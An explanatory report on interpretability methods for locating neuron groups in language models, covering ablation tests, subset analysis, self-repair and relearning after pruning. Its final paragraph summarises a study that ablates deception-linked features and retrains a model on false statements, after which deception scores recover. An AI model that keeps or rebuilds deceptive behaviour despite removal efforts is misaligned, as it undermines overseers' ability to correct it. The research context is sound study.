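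The 28 neurons meet this condition, since their activations rise and fall with the sum. In *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire, the company behind the work, also shows very similar firing patterns for the same neuron across the four tasks. The strongest evidence about what layer 18 represents comes from swapping activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer directions from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. The reverse swap, from "6+8=" into a question about months, produced "February".

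The layer therefore seems to hold the sum, not the month. Even when the model answered a question about months incorrectly, the swap recovered the correct sum in 63% of attempts. A researcher who had searched using only questions about months might have called the same neurons "month neurons". Even the name "addition neurons" may be too broad or too narrow, because Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two dates are.

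## What happens when every subset of a small group is tested?

Once a group is small enough, a researcher can test every combination of its neurons instead of ranking them. Six neurons form 2⁶ = 64 subsets, counting the empty one and the full six. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 for six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour, after "an", words beginning with a vowel. One can also work out from their results which neurons a narrowing loop would have kept.

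### Finding groups before naming a concept

The searches in the previous section started from a task, such as agreement or addition. Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire instead looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together, then asked what those neurons do. They ran ten million prompts through the model, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added about 500,000 more from sources such as computer code and quiz questions.

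For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the last token with

$$a_i=\left|\,m_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial m_i}\right|,$$

where $\hat y$ is the word or word piece that the model considers most likely to come next. This is the familiar activation times gradient, without its sign. They kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which makes 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers because the important neurons there seemed less concentrated. As a check, they scored the neurons in layer 18 on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found for addition, and 14 of the 15 on the reference list for weekdays.

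Shilov and colleagues next counted how often each pair of neurons appears in the lists for the same prompts. The raw count is misleading because neurons that matter for many prompts will often coincide by chance. Suppose two neurons each appear for 10,000 of the ten million prompts. They should coincide by chance about 10 times, give or take 3, so 1,000 coincidences would be about 313 standard deviations above chance. Two neurons that each appear for a million prompts should coincide by chance about 100,000 times. For them, 101,000 coincidences would be less than 4 standard deviations above chance, even though that count is 101 times the first pair's. They linked two neurons only if the pair coincided at least five times and at least 8 standard deviations more often than expected by chance.

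They then split this network into groups with the Leiden algorithm. *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018) introduced it to fix a flaw in the older Louvain algorithm, which can return groups whose members are not connected to one another. The criterion for the split comes from *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (2011) and has one setting, γ. Links within a group should be denser than γ, and links between groups sparser. If the two neurons with a score of 313 had no other links, they would form a pair at γ = 256 but separate at γ = 512. No single value suits every mechanism, so Shilov and colleagues used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled all the groups of up to 128 neurons.

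Shilov and colleagues left 17 "always on" neurons out of the groups because each ranked in the top five of its layer for more than 20% of prompts. Like the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand, these reveal little about any particular behaviour. The model may work badly without them, however, so they stayed active in the tests that ablate everything else.

### Three tests for each group

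The groups were tested on another ten million prompts, using zero ablation at the last token only. Attention and the MLP layers outside the tested set stayed intact. The damage was measured by KL divergence.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | Passes if KL is |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
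| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

The limit of 0.7 is close to the 0.69 in the earlier example, where a model goes from certainty to an even split. At 0.2, a model that started out certain would still give its original answer a probability of about 82%. A group whose removal causes a KL of 0.4 falls between the two limits, so it fails the necessity test even though it has some effect.

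Layer necessity rules out a kind of false positive. Suppose attention already puts "are" ahead of "is" by 0.5, and a layer has only two neurons, B and D. B adds 1 to the logit of "are", and D subtracts 1. Removing B makes the model choose "is", and keeping only B makes it choose "are", so B looks both necessary and sufficient. But removing the whole layer still leaves "are" ahead by 0.5, because B only offsets D.

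Shilov and colleagues listed each group's layers in order and tested every unbroken stretch of the list. A group passes if any stretch passes, so a group in six layers has 21 chances. This lets them find groups that account for only part of the model's computation, but it also makes it easier for a group to pass by luck.

### The six neurons after "an"

One group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an". The group is therefore specific to "an", but it may not matter for most uses of the word. To test this, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group passed the tests on them. They focused on six of the group's neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

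| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the probability of the top word |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Ablate everything except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word had an average probability of 0.57 before any ablation, so a change of 0.42 is large. For example, the model completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but with the group ablated it ranks "crucial" higher, which is ungrammatical after "an". Ablating six random neurons changed most predictions very little.

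Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers are enough to preserve most predictions. The four always-on neurons aren't enough by themselves, since keeping only those four gives the 3.15 in the second row. But because the ten include those four, this result doesn't show that the other six are enough without them.

Removing six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all 86,016, possibly because some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. If so, this would be an example in a real language model of the problem from the section on minimal groups, where adding neurons to a group can make it perform worse.

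Ablating the six neurons made almost no difference on a small share of prompts. These include set phrases such as "to give you an", where the model can presumably predict "example" from the phrase itself.

### All 64 subsets

Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of the group's six neurons on 100 prompts for which the full group passes the necessity and sufficiency tests. For each combination, they ablated all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. The table lists their reported averages for some of the subsets, with L14:11888 meaning neuron 11,888 in layer 14.

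| Neurons left active, out of the six | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888 alone | 0.68 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

When L14:11888 is the only one of the six neurons left active, the damage falls from 4.56 to 0.68, the largest reduction any of the six produces alone. But removing it while the other five are active makes almost no difference, and the same is true of each of the others. A researcher who ablated the six one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them matters.

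This is the "redundant voting" that the toy network in the first section reproduced by addition. The same kind of network shows how KL divergence grows as neurons are removed. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the logit of a vowel word, and a consonant word starts 6 ahead. With all six active, the vowel word leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8%. Removing one neuron gives a KL divergence of 0.01, removing two gives 0.11, three gives 0.68, and all six gives 5.97. Each remaining neuron still adds 2, but losing the first one or two changes the softmax probabilities relatively little because the vowel word still has a comfortable lead.

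The neurons could also be spare copies of one another, like the inputs to an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from an ADDER gate, in which the inputs add up. This matters for narrowing because the smallest fully faithful circuit needs only one input to each OR gate but every input to each ADDER gate.

The "an" group doesn't fit either description exactly. L14:11888 has a stronger effect than L5:3846 when each acts alone, but L5:3846 does at least as well when each is paired with L12:14182. If the contributions added up, the stronger neuron would also be the better partner. L14:11888 and L12:14182 seem to have partly overlapping effects, while L5:3846 seems to add something different. However, these results are averages over 100 prompts, and the neurons' contributions may vary from prompt to prompt, which could also reverse the order.

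### Running the loop by hand

The published figures are enough to work out most of the narrowing loop, which starts with the six neurons, removes one at a time, and keeps each removal if the mean KL stays at or below 0.2. The steps that follow are inferred from those figures, since Shilov and colleagues did not run such a loop and do not give a value for every intermediate step. Where a value is missing, a group is assumed to pass if it contains a smaller group that passes.

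| What the loop removes first | What it tries next | Neurons it ends with |
|---|---|---|
| L14:11888 (0.06 to 0.07, passes) | L5:3846 (0.65, fails) | L5:3846 and, for example, L12:14182 |
| L5:3846 (0.06 to 0.07, passes) | L14:11888 (0.65, fails) | L14:11888 and at least one other |
| The other four (0.07, passes) | L5:3846 (0.68, fails) | L14:11888 and L5:3846 |

If the loop removes either L14:11888 or L5:3846, the other becomes indispensable. A researcher who removed L14:11888 first would report that L5:3846 is essential, and might never learn that the discarded neuron was the strongest in the group. Another researcher with the same data and the same limit could remove L5:3846 first and report that L14:11888 is essential. Each would be right about their own pruned group, which does break without that neuron, but neither neuron is essential to the original six.

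No pruning order can end with a single neuron, because even the strongest one scores 0.68 by itself, which is above the limit. The smallest passing subset of these six therefore has two neurons, L14:11888 and L5:3846. The pair of L5:3846 and L12:14182 is borderline because "about 0.2" could fall on either side of the limit. If that pair fails, a loop that has removed L14:11888 will have to keep three neurons.

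Ranking the neurons by ablating each in turn doesn't give a clear order either, because all six scores are within about 0.01 of each other. Removing neurons in batches could avoid the problem by luck. A first batch of L2:5664, L8:13390 and L13:3604 would leave the three most useful neurons in place. A batch of those three would fail with 2.20, and the loop would have to restore them and try a smaller batch.

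The result depends on the limit as much as on the order. If the limit were 0.7 instead of 0.2, L14:11888 would pass alone with a score of 0.68, and the four neurons other than L14:11888 and L5:3846 would pass together with 0.65. These two groups share no neurons, so none of the six would belong to every passing group. If the limit were 0.05, the loop could not start, because even all six neurons together score 0.06.

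The choice of prompts also favours the group, because all 100 are prompts on which it had already passed. This excludes phrases like "to give you an" and guarantees that the full six do well and that removing them does harm. The other 62 subsets were not selected for in this way, so comparing them is more informative than the scores with all six kept or all six removed. Every figure is an average, so 0.65 could mean moderate damage on all 100 prompts or severe damage on a few. The loop's result for L5:3846 might also differ from one prompt to the next.

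### A neuron that the loop can't remove

Other groups are less robust to losing neurons. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name that appeared earlier in the text. In one example, a text describes malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe and later breaks off at "should check the". The full model continues with "Delta", but without the group it continues with "location".

When Shilov and colleagues tested the subsets of this group, they found that removing L23:6134 alone raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. If the loop removed this neuron first, it would have to restore it. Removing it later should fail too, unless removing another neuron repaired the damage. The loop would therefore keep L23:6134 whatever order it followed, and researchers who repeated the search would agree on that neuron.

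But this doesn't mean that L23:6134 copies the name by itself. Attention heads are known to copy earlier text, and the group may work alongside them, a possibility Shilov and colleagues did not test. An indispensable neuron could perform just one step of the copying, with the other steps happening outside the group.

Testing subsets is worthwhile even if one only wants a list of neurons, because it can reveal differences that the list doesn't show. The six neurons for vowels after "an" and the seven for copying a name pass the same three tests, but one group still works after losing any one neuron, while the other has at least one neuron it can't work without.

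### Which subsets are enough to change an answer?

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. It starts from a demonstration by Goodfire with Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. The model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain, but removing 18 neurons makes it say "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons instead leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.91.

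The demonstration comes from the Nick Cammarata essay that motivated Shilov and colleagues. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron might play a different role when it fires with others. Subset tests are relevant to part of this concern because they measure how a neuron's effect depends on the others in the group, but they don't cover neurons outside it.

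Yavuz used three smaller models and questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted the answer to this example as flipped if the model then gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar". Replacing 12 random neurons in the same way never flipped an answer.

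| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

For "an", Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that are enough to keep the prediction, while Yavuz looked for neurons that are enough to change one. His subsets are closer to the blocking sets from the section on minimal groups. Two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer are two ways of breaking it, so they don't show that the model stores the answer twice. Breaking the prediction in the "an" group takes at least two neurons, whereas a single neuron was enough in 8 of Yavuz's 28 flipped questions.

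The number of neurons needed to flip an answer depends partly on how far ahead the right answer was. Non-overlapping subsets were found for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. This resembles the toy example, in which changing the head start changed whether neuron A was necessary. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, and because the questions with small leads may differ in other ways.

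The replacement values also insert information. Patching all 12 neurons typically raised the wrong answer's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Some of this effect on the right answer did not depend on "Simba", since activations taken from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably.

#### A warning about zero ablation

Yavuz's other experiment is more troubling for the "an" results because it uses zero ablation, the only kind Shilov and colleagues used. He gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two options, A and B, and chose 12 neurons by how much damage zeroing them did. Zeroing the group cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the group had almost the same effect on reworded questions and cut the lead by 24% on ten new ones.

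However, replacing the same activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing. The neurons were nearly constant, with a typical activation of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12 between questions. They behave like the "constant neuron" in the earlier table of replacement values. The model needs their signal to answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal is related to Paris or any other city. He tested all 4,096 subsets and found that the effects added up almost perfectly, but those tests could not show whether the signal was specific to a city.

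The evidence for the "an" group is stronger, because nearly all the prompts where it passes end in "an", whereas a neuron that the model needs for every kind of text would also pass on other prompts. But the group's activations may well be nearly constant across prompts that end in "an", so swapping them between two such prompts might have no effect. A better control would take the activations from matched text ending in "a". If the model then began to favour words that start with consonants, this would be stronger evidence that the neurons encode the difference between the two articles.

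### How much do such groups explain?

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups that pass the tests. The table gives a few examples, with the model's probability for each word in brackets.

| What the group does | Neurons | End of the prompt | Full model | Without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "put into five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
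| Detects a plural -s | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are (0.13) | leaders (0.53) |
| Multiplies | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Holds back the word "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (0.21) | fractions (0.74) |

The second group is close to this report's running example. Without its nine neurons, which all lie in the first seven layers, the model continues as if the text had said "some NGO". But the group may respond to the ending rather than to the plural in general, and so would not help with "children". The two neurons in the last group make the word "fraction" less likely. A search for neurons that affect the word could find them, so it should also check the direction of the effect.

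At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A prompt counts even if the group accounts for only one layer's contribution, with the rest of the model intact. The share falls to 8.7% if one group must account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. When groups are limited to 16 neurons, the share for at least one layer is 6.7%, so most of the coverage doesn't require groups near the maximum of 128.

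Some prompts would pass by chance, given thousands of groups and many stretches of layers to try. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled the neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and the layers it occupied. The shuffled groups explained 2.91% of prompts. This figure comes from a separate run with one million prompts for discovery, so it should be compared with the 9.94% that the original groups explained in that run, rather than the 10.3% from the other run.

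Nearly a third of the coverage in that run could therefore occur without the right combination of neurons. This is a demanding baseline, though, because every neuron in the shuffled groups came from a group that had explained something. If one neuron accounts for most of a layer's effect, as L23:6134 might, a shuffled group that includes it could pass because of that neuron alone. The baseline therefore measures the value of the grouping more than that of the neurons. The choice of score also mattered. Groups built from the most active neurons, without gradients, covered less than 3% of prompts and did slightly worse than the shuffled ones.

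Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort 5,281 of the groups by what they do. All came from the γ = 256 search and had passed on at least ten held-out prompts.

| Behaviour | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing part of a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
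| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most of the groups complete set phrases such as "each other" or suppress a particular word. Topics such as football or abstract algebra, which are closer to what people usually mean by a concept, account for only 3% of the explained prompts. Few groups deal with grammar, but each applies to many prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and treat the coverage figures as stronger evidence.

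They suggest that training may set aside a few neurons for behaviours that are frequent and need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket, because this reduces interference from other functions. They did not test this, and frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find. The method can miss a group if the prompts contain too few examples of its behaviour, if the gradient score misses some of its neurons, or if the algorithm splits it up. Each neuron can belong to only one group at a given value of γ, so a neuron that serves two functions may be missing from the group for one of them. Small groups may therefore explain more than the 10.3% found.

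The method also examines neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", it can find neurons that add the numbers at the equals sign, but it can't connect them to neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at earlier tokens. Similarly, in "The parents near the car", it can't connect neurons that help choose the verb at "car" to neurons that process the plural subject three words earlier.

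## Why can a concept survive the removal of its neurons?

Suppose a researcher ablates a core group that passed every sufficiency test, and the model still matches its verbs to its subjects. Other neurons may already have encoded whether the subject is plural, well enough for the model to choose the right verb without the core group. Later parts of the network may also change their output to compensate for the ablation within the same forward pass, which researchers call self-repair. If the researcher trained the model further after the ablation, the remaining neurons may have learned the concept again.

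Only relearning changes the model's weights, so testing the model before any retraining rules it out. To tell copies from self-repair, the researcher ablates neuron A again while holding every later component at the activation it had in the intact model, so that none can respond. If this does more damage than the first ablation, later components were compensating.

The table shows this for neuron A, which adds 0.5 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", and neuron B, which is in a later layer. Each entry is the change in the logit difference.

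| What neuron B does | Ablate A | Ablate A, hold B at its normal activation | Ablate A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: always adds 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Backup: adds nothing normally, but 0.3 when A is missing | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Counterweight: always cancels 60% of what A adds | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The backup and the counterweight look the same until the researcher ablates both neurons. The backup replaces part of A's work, whereas the counterweight was cancelling part of A's contribution and stops when there is nothing to cancel. In the counterweight case, A's net contribution was therefore only 0.2 to begin with. Researchers have used "self-repair" for both.

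### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first examples came from attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes "Mary gave the apple to" with "John". "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and "negative name mover" heads have the opposite effect. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, other heads, called "backup name movers" in the paper, began to copy the name, which they do not normally do in this task.

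McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured how the ablation changed each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

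In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 raise the answer's logit by more than it had before. The name "Hydra effect" comes from the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which often lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the attention layer was ablated. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation for losing a layer tracked that layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

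McGrath and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a toy model in which a component $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and a later component $f$ responds to it:

$$y=x+f,\qquad f_{\text{erasure}}=-x,\qquad f_{\text{repair}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In both cases, setting $x$ to zero raises $f$ by $u$ and leaves the output unchanged. But the output is always 0 with erasure and always $u$ with repair. A researcher who records only how much a later component changes cannot tell erasure from repair.

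An early explanation was that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might teach the network to cope with missing parts. Dropout can't fully explain this robustness, because the Chinchilla model shows it too and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that even without dropout, training may occasionally break components, which would similarly favor networks that can cope with the loss.

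### Measuring the repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to individual heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

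Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training text, and repeated the measurements on other models. Later components compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, though on average only partly. The amount of compensation for the same head varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation. They concluded that this self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

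One source turned out to be a piece of arithmetic at the end of the network. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything else in the stream counts for slightly more. If $S$ is the factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, and nothing else responds, then

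$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no later neuron or head behaves differently.

How often the factor shrinks depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the factor shrank in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they treat as a rough indication. Their introduction calls this 30% of the self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the head's direct effect.

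A researcher who measures the logit difference between two verbs should see much less of this kind of repair than one who measures a single logit. Multiplying a logit of 15 by 1.02 adds 0.30, but multiplying a logit difference of 2 by the same factor adds only 0.04.

MLP neurons account for some of the rest. In the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most on a given token usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure". Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet in over 40% of the cases examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ between prompts, though. For the Pythia head studied most closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher couldn't switch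 off self-repair by ablating a short, fixed list of neurons.

The backup name movers are also less specialised than their name suggests, since they copy names on ordinary text too. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the regular name movers read, they began to copy names in the original task as well. One hypothesis is that each layer improves a running guess at the next token, so a later head can do a job that an earlier one left undone. This doesn't fit every head, since those that handle very basic jobs, such as finding the previous token, do not seem to have such replacements.

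### Counterweights in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons strongly influenced the verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the activation of a single neuron in layer 18 with its value on the partner statement shrank the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53%. This swap removes the original signal and also inserts the opposite one, so if the response is linear, removal alone would shrink the margin about half as much.

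Ahmad and colleagues did not stop at one replacement value. They moved the neuron along a scale, $\lambda$, on which +1 is its normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. At each step, they measured how much a later neuron or direction $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

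A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would contribute nothing new until the signal fell past some threshold, and then its contribution would rise. A counterweight opposes the neuron in proportion to the neuron's signal, so it should give a line with a negative slope. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights, and 16 had positive slopes, meaning they passed the signal on. The lines, fitted at +1, 0 and −1, predicted the results at +0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B reduced the margin for the right answer by 2.1 in the intact model, but increased it by 3.9 once the researchers had pushed the earlier signal far enough in the opposite direction.

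Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the names task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that existed before the ablation.

This is good evidence against a hidden switch for true-or-false verdicts, but it does not show that backups never exist. The researchers picked the directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and they certify the line only between +1 and −1. The results are also averages over hundreds of statements, so they don't fully explain why repair varies so much from token to token. Differences in dose could explain part of that variation, since a resampled activation lands at a different $\lambda$ each time.

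Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The two studies may differ so much because Ahmad and colleagues measured the margin between two answers, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the stream the way a deletion does.

The scale also helps explain why ablation methods disagree. The "plural" neuron from the earlier comparison of replacement values has an activation of 2 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones. On a plural sentence, mean ablation puts it at $\lambda=0$, while zero ablation puts it at $\lambda=-1$, its value on a singular sentence. The nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's questions about capital cities had an activation of about 2.53. If such a neuron's activation differs between two prompts by 0.12, the typical variation for these neurons, setting it to zero puts it about 42 units from the midpoint, far outside the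 range the model normally produces.

### How compensation distorts the loop

Self-repair makes a single ablation understate what a component contributes by itself. Suppose neuron A contributes 0.5, but later parts make up 0.3 of that when A is removed, while neuron C contributes 0.3 with no compensation. Ablating them one at a time gives scores of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for C, so a researcher who ranks the neurons only once would discard A first.

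Rescoring the neurons after each cut can correct this if the search includes the compensating neuron. A backup scores zero in the intact model, so the loop removes it early, and A's score then rises to 0.5. If the loop removes the least helpful neurons first, it also removes a counterweight early, because the model does better without it. The correction fails if the loop removes A and its backup in the same batch. It also fails if the compensation comes from an attention head, because a search restricted to MLP neurons never removes the head, and A's score stays at 0.2 however many rounds the loop runs.

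Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how this affects circuit searches. A few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so even greatly underestimating their importance will rarely push one below the threshold. Components near the threshold are more likely to be wrongly dropped, particularly if the model compensates heavily for some of them and not at all for others. In narrowing, the last few neurons to survive or be removed are therefore worth retesting, for example by ablating them while holding the later layers fixed.

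### A ratio for redundancy

The effect of ablating a set of neurons, divided by the sum of the effects of ablating its members separately, shows how much they depend on one another. For a set $G$,

$$R_G=\frac{|d_G|}{\sum_{i\in G}|d_i|},$$

where $d$ is the change caused by an ablation. The table applies it to the arrangements of A and B from the start of this section, and to a chain in which B only passes on A's signal. Effects are sizes, without their signs.

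| Arrangement | A alone | B alone | Both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Backup | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Counterweight | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A ratio above 1 means that the neurons compensate for each other, so separate ablations understate the set's effect. The six neurons for vowels after "an" have a ratio at least in the dozens when the effect is measured by KL divergence. A ratio below 1 means that separate ablations count the same effect more than once. The ratio also depends on the output measure. The two copies have a ratio of 1 on the logit difference because their contributions add up. But if either copy is enough to get the verb right, neither ablation alone changes accuracy, and the ratio's denominator is zero.

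Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, used this ratio on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. He ablated sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. Each set of three contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, usually linked to the same biological process, such as cell division. He measured the effect as the shift in layer-17 feature activations, in standard deviations, across 200 cells.

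The ratio was 0.74 for pairs in an earlier experiment, and averaged 0.59 for the seven sets of three whose features shared a process. If the features had equal effects, removing the second would add 48% of the effect it has alone, and removing the third would add 29%. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy that deepens with each feature removed. He calls a ratio above 1 "synergy", and found it in only 7 of 5,000 measured effects.

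The labels are easy to misread. By this definition, the six neurons after "an" would show synergy, although they clearly compensate for each other. The low ratios in Geneformer do not show that each feature is a spare copy, because the features come from successive layers and one may feed the next. A pure chain would give 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triples. Effects in opposite directions also lower the ratio, because the denominator adds up their sizes. With only eight sets of three, all from a model of cells, the results are weak evidence about neurons in language models.

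### When the concept returns after training

Retraining makes survival much harder to interpret. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they respond to place names than to other words, a method taken from Antverg and Belinkov. They removed the top half and retrained the models on the same task. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, for all types of name. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

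| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained nearly all of it within two epochs of retraining. The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, layer 6, but after retraining they were most common in layer 4. Many of the neurons that now responded to place names had previously responded to related words. One neuron in layer 5, for example, had fired on "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and later also fired on "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over the concept, but warn that the relationship is loose.

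The DistilGPT2 results are less clear. Removing random neurons did far more damage than removing the neurons most tied to place names, so the top-ranked half was not the half the model needed most. After eight epochs of retraining, the model pruned of its place-name neurons was also better than the original, so the extra training evidently did more than repair the damage from pruning.

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) repeated a cycle of ablation and training ten times on DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters. In each cycle, he ablated up to 50 sparse-autoencoder features that seemed tied to deception, then trained the model for five epochs on only false statements. A "Deception Score" fell after each ablation and recovered during training, often to a higher level than before. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 41.5 to 56.5.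 Kapelko takes the recovery as evidence that deception is redundant and distributed in the model.

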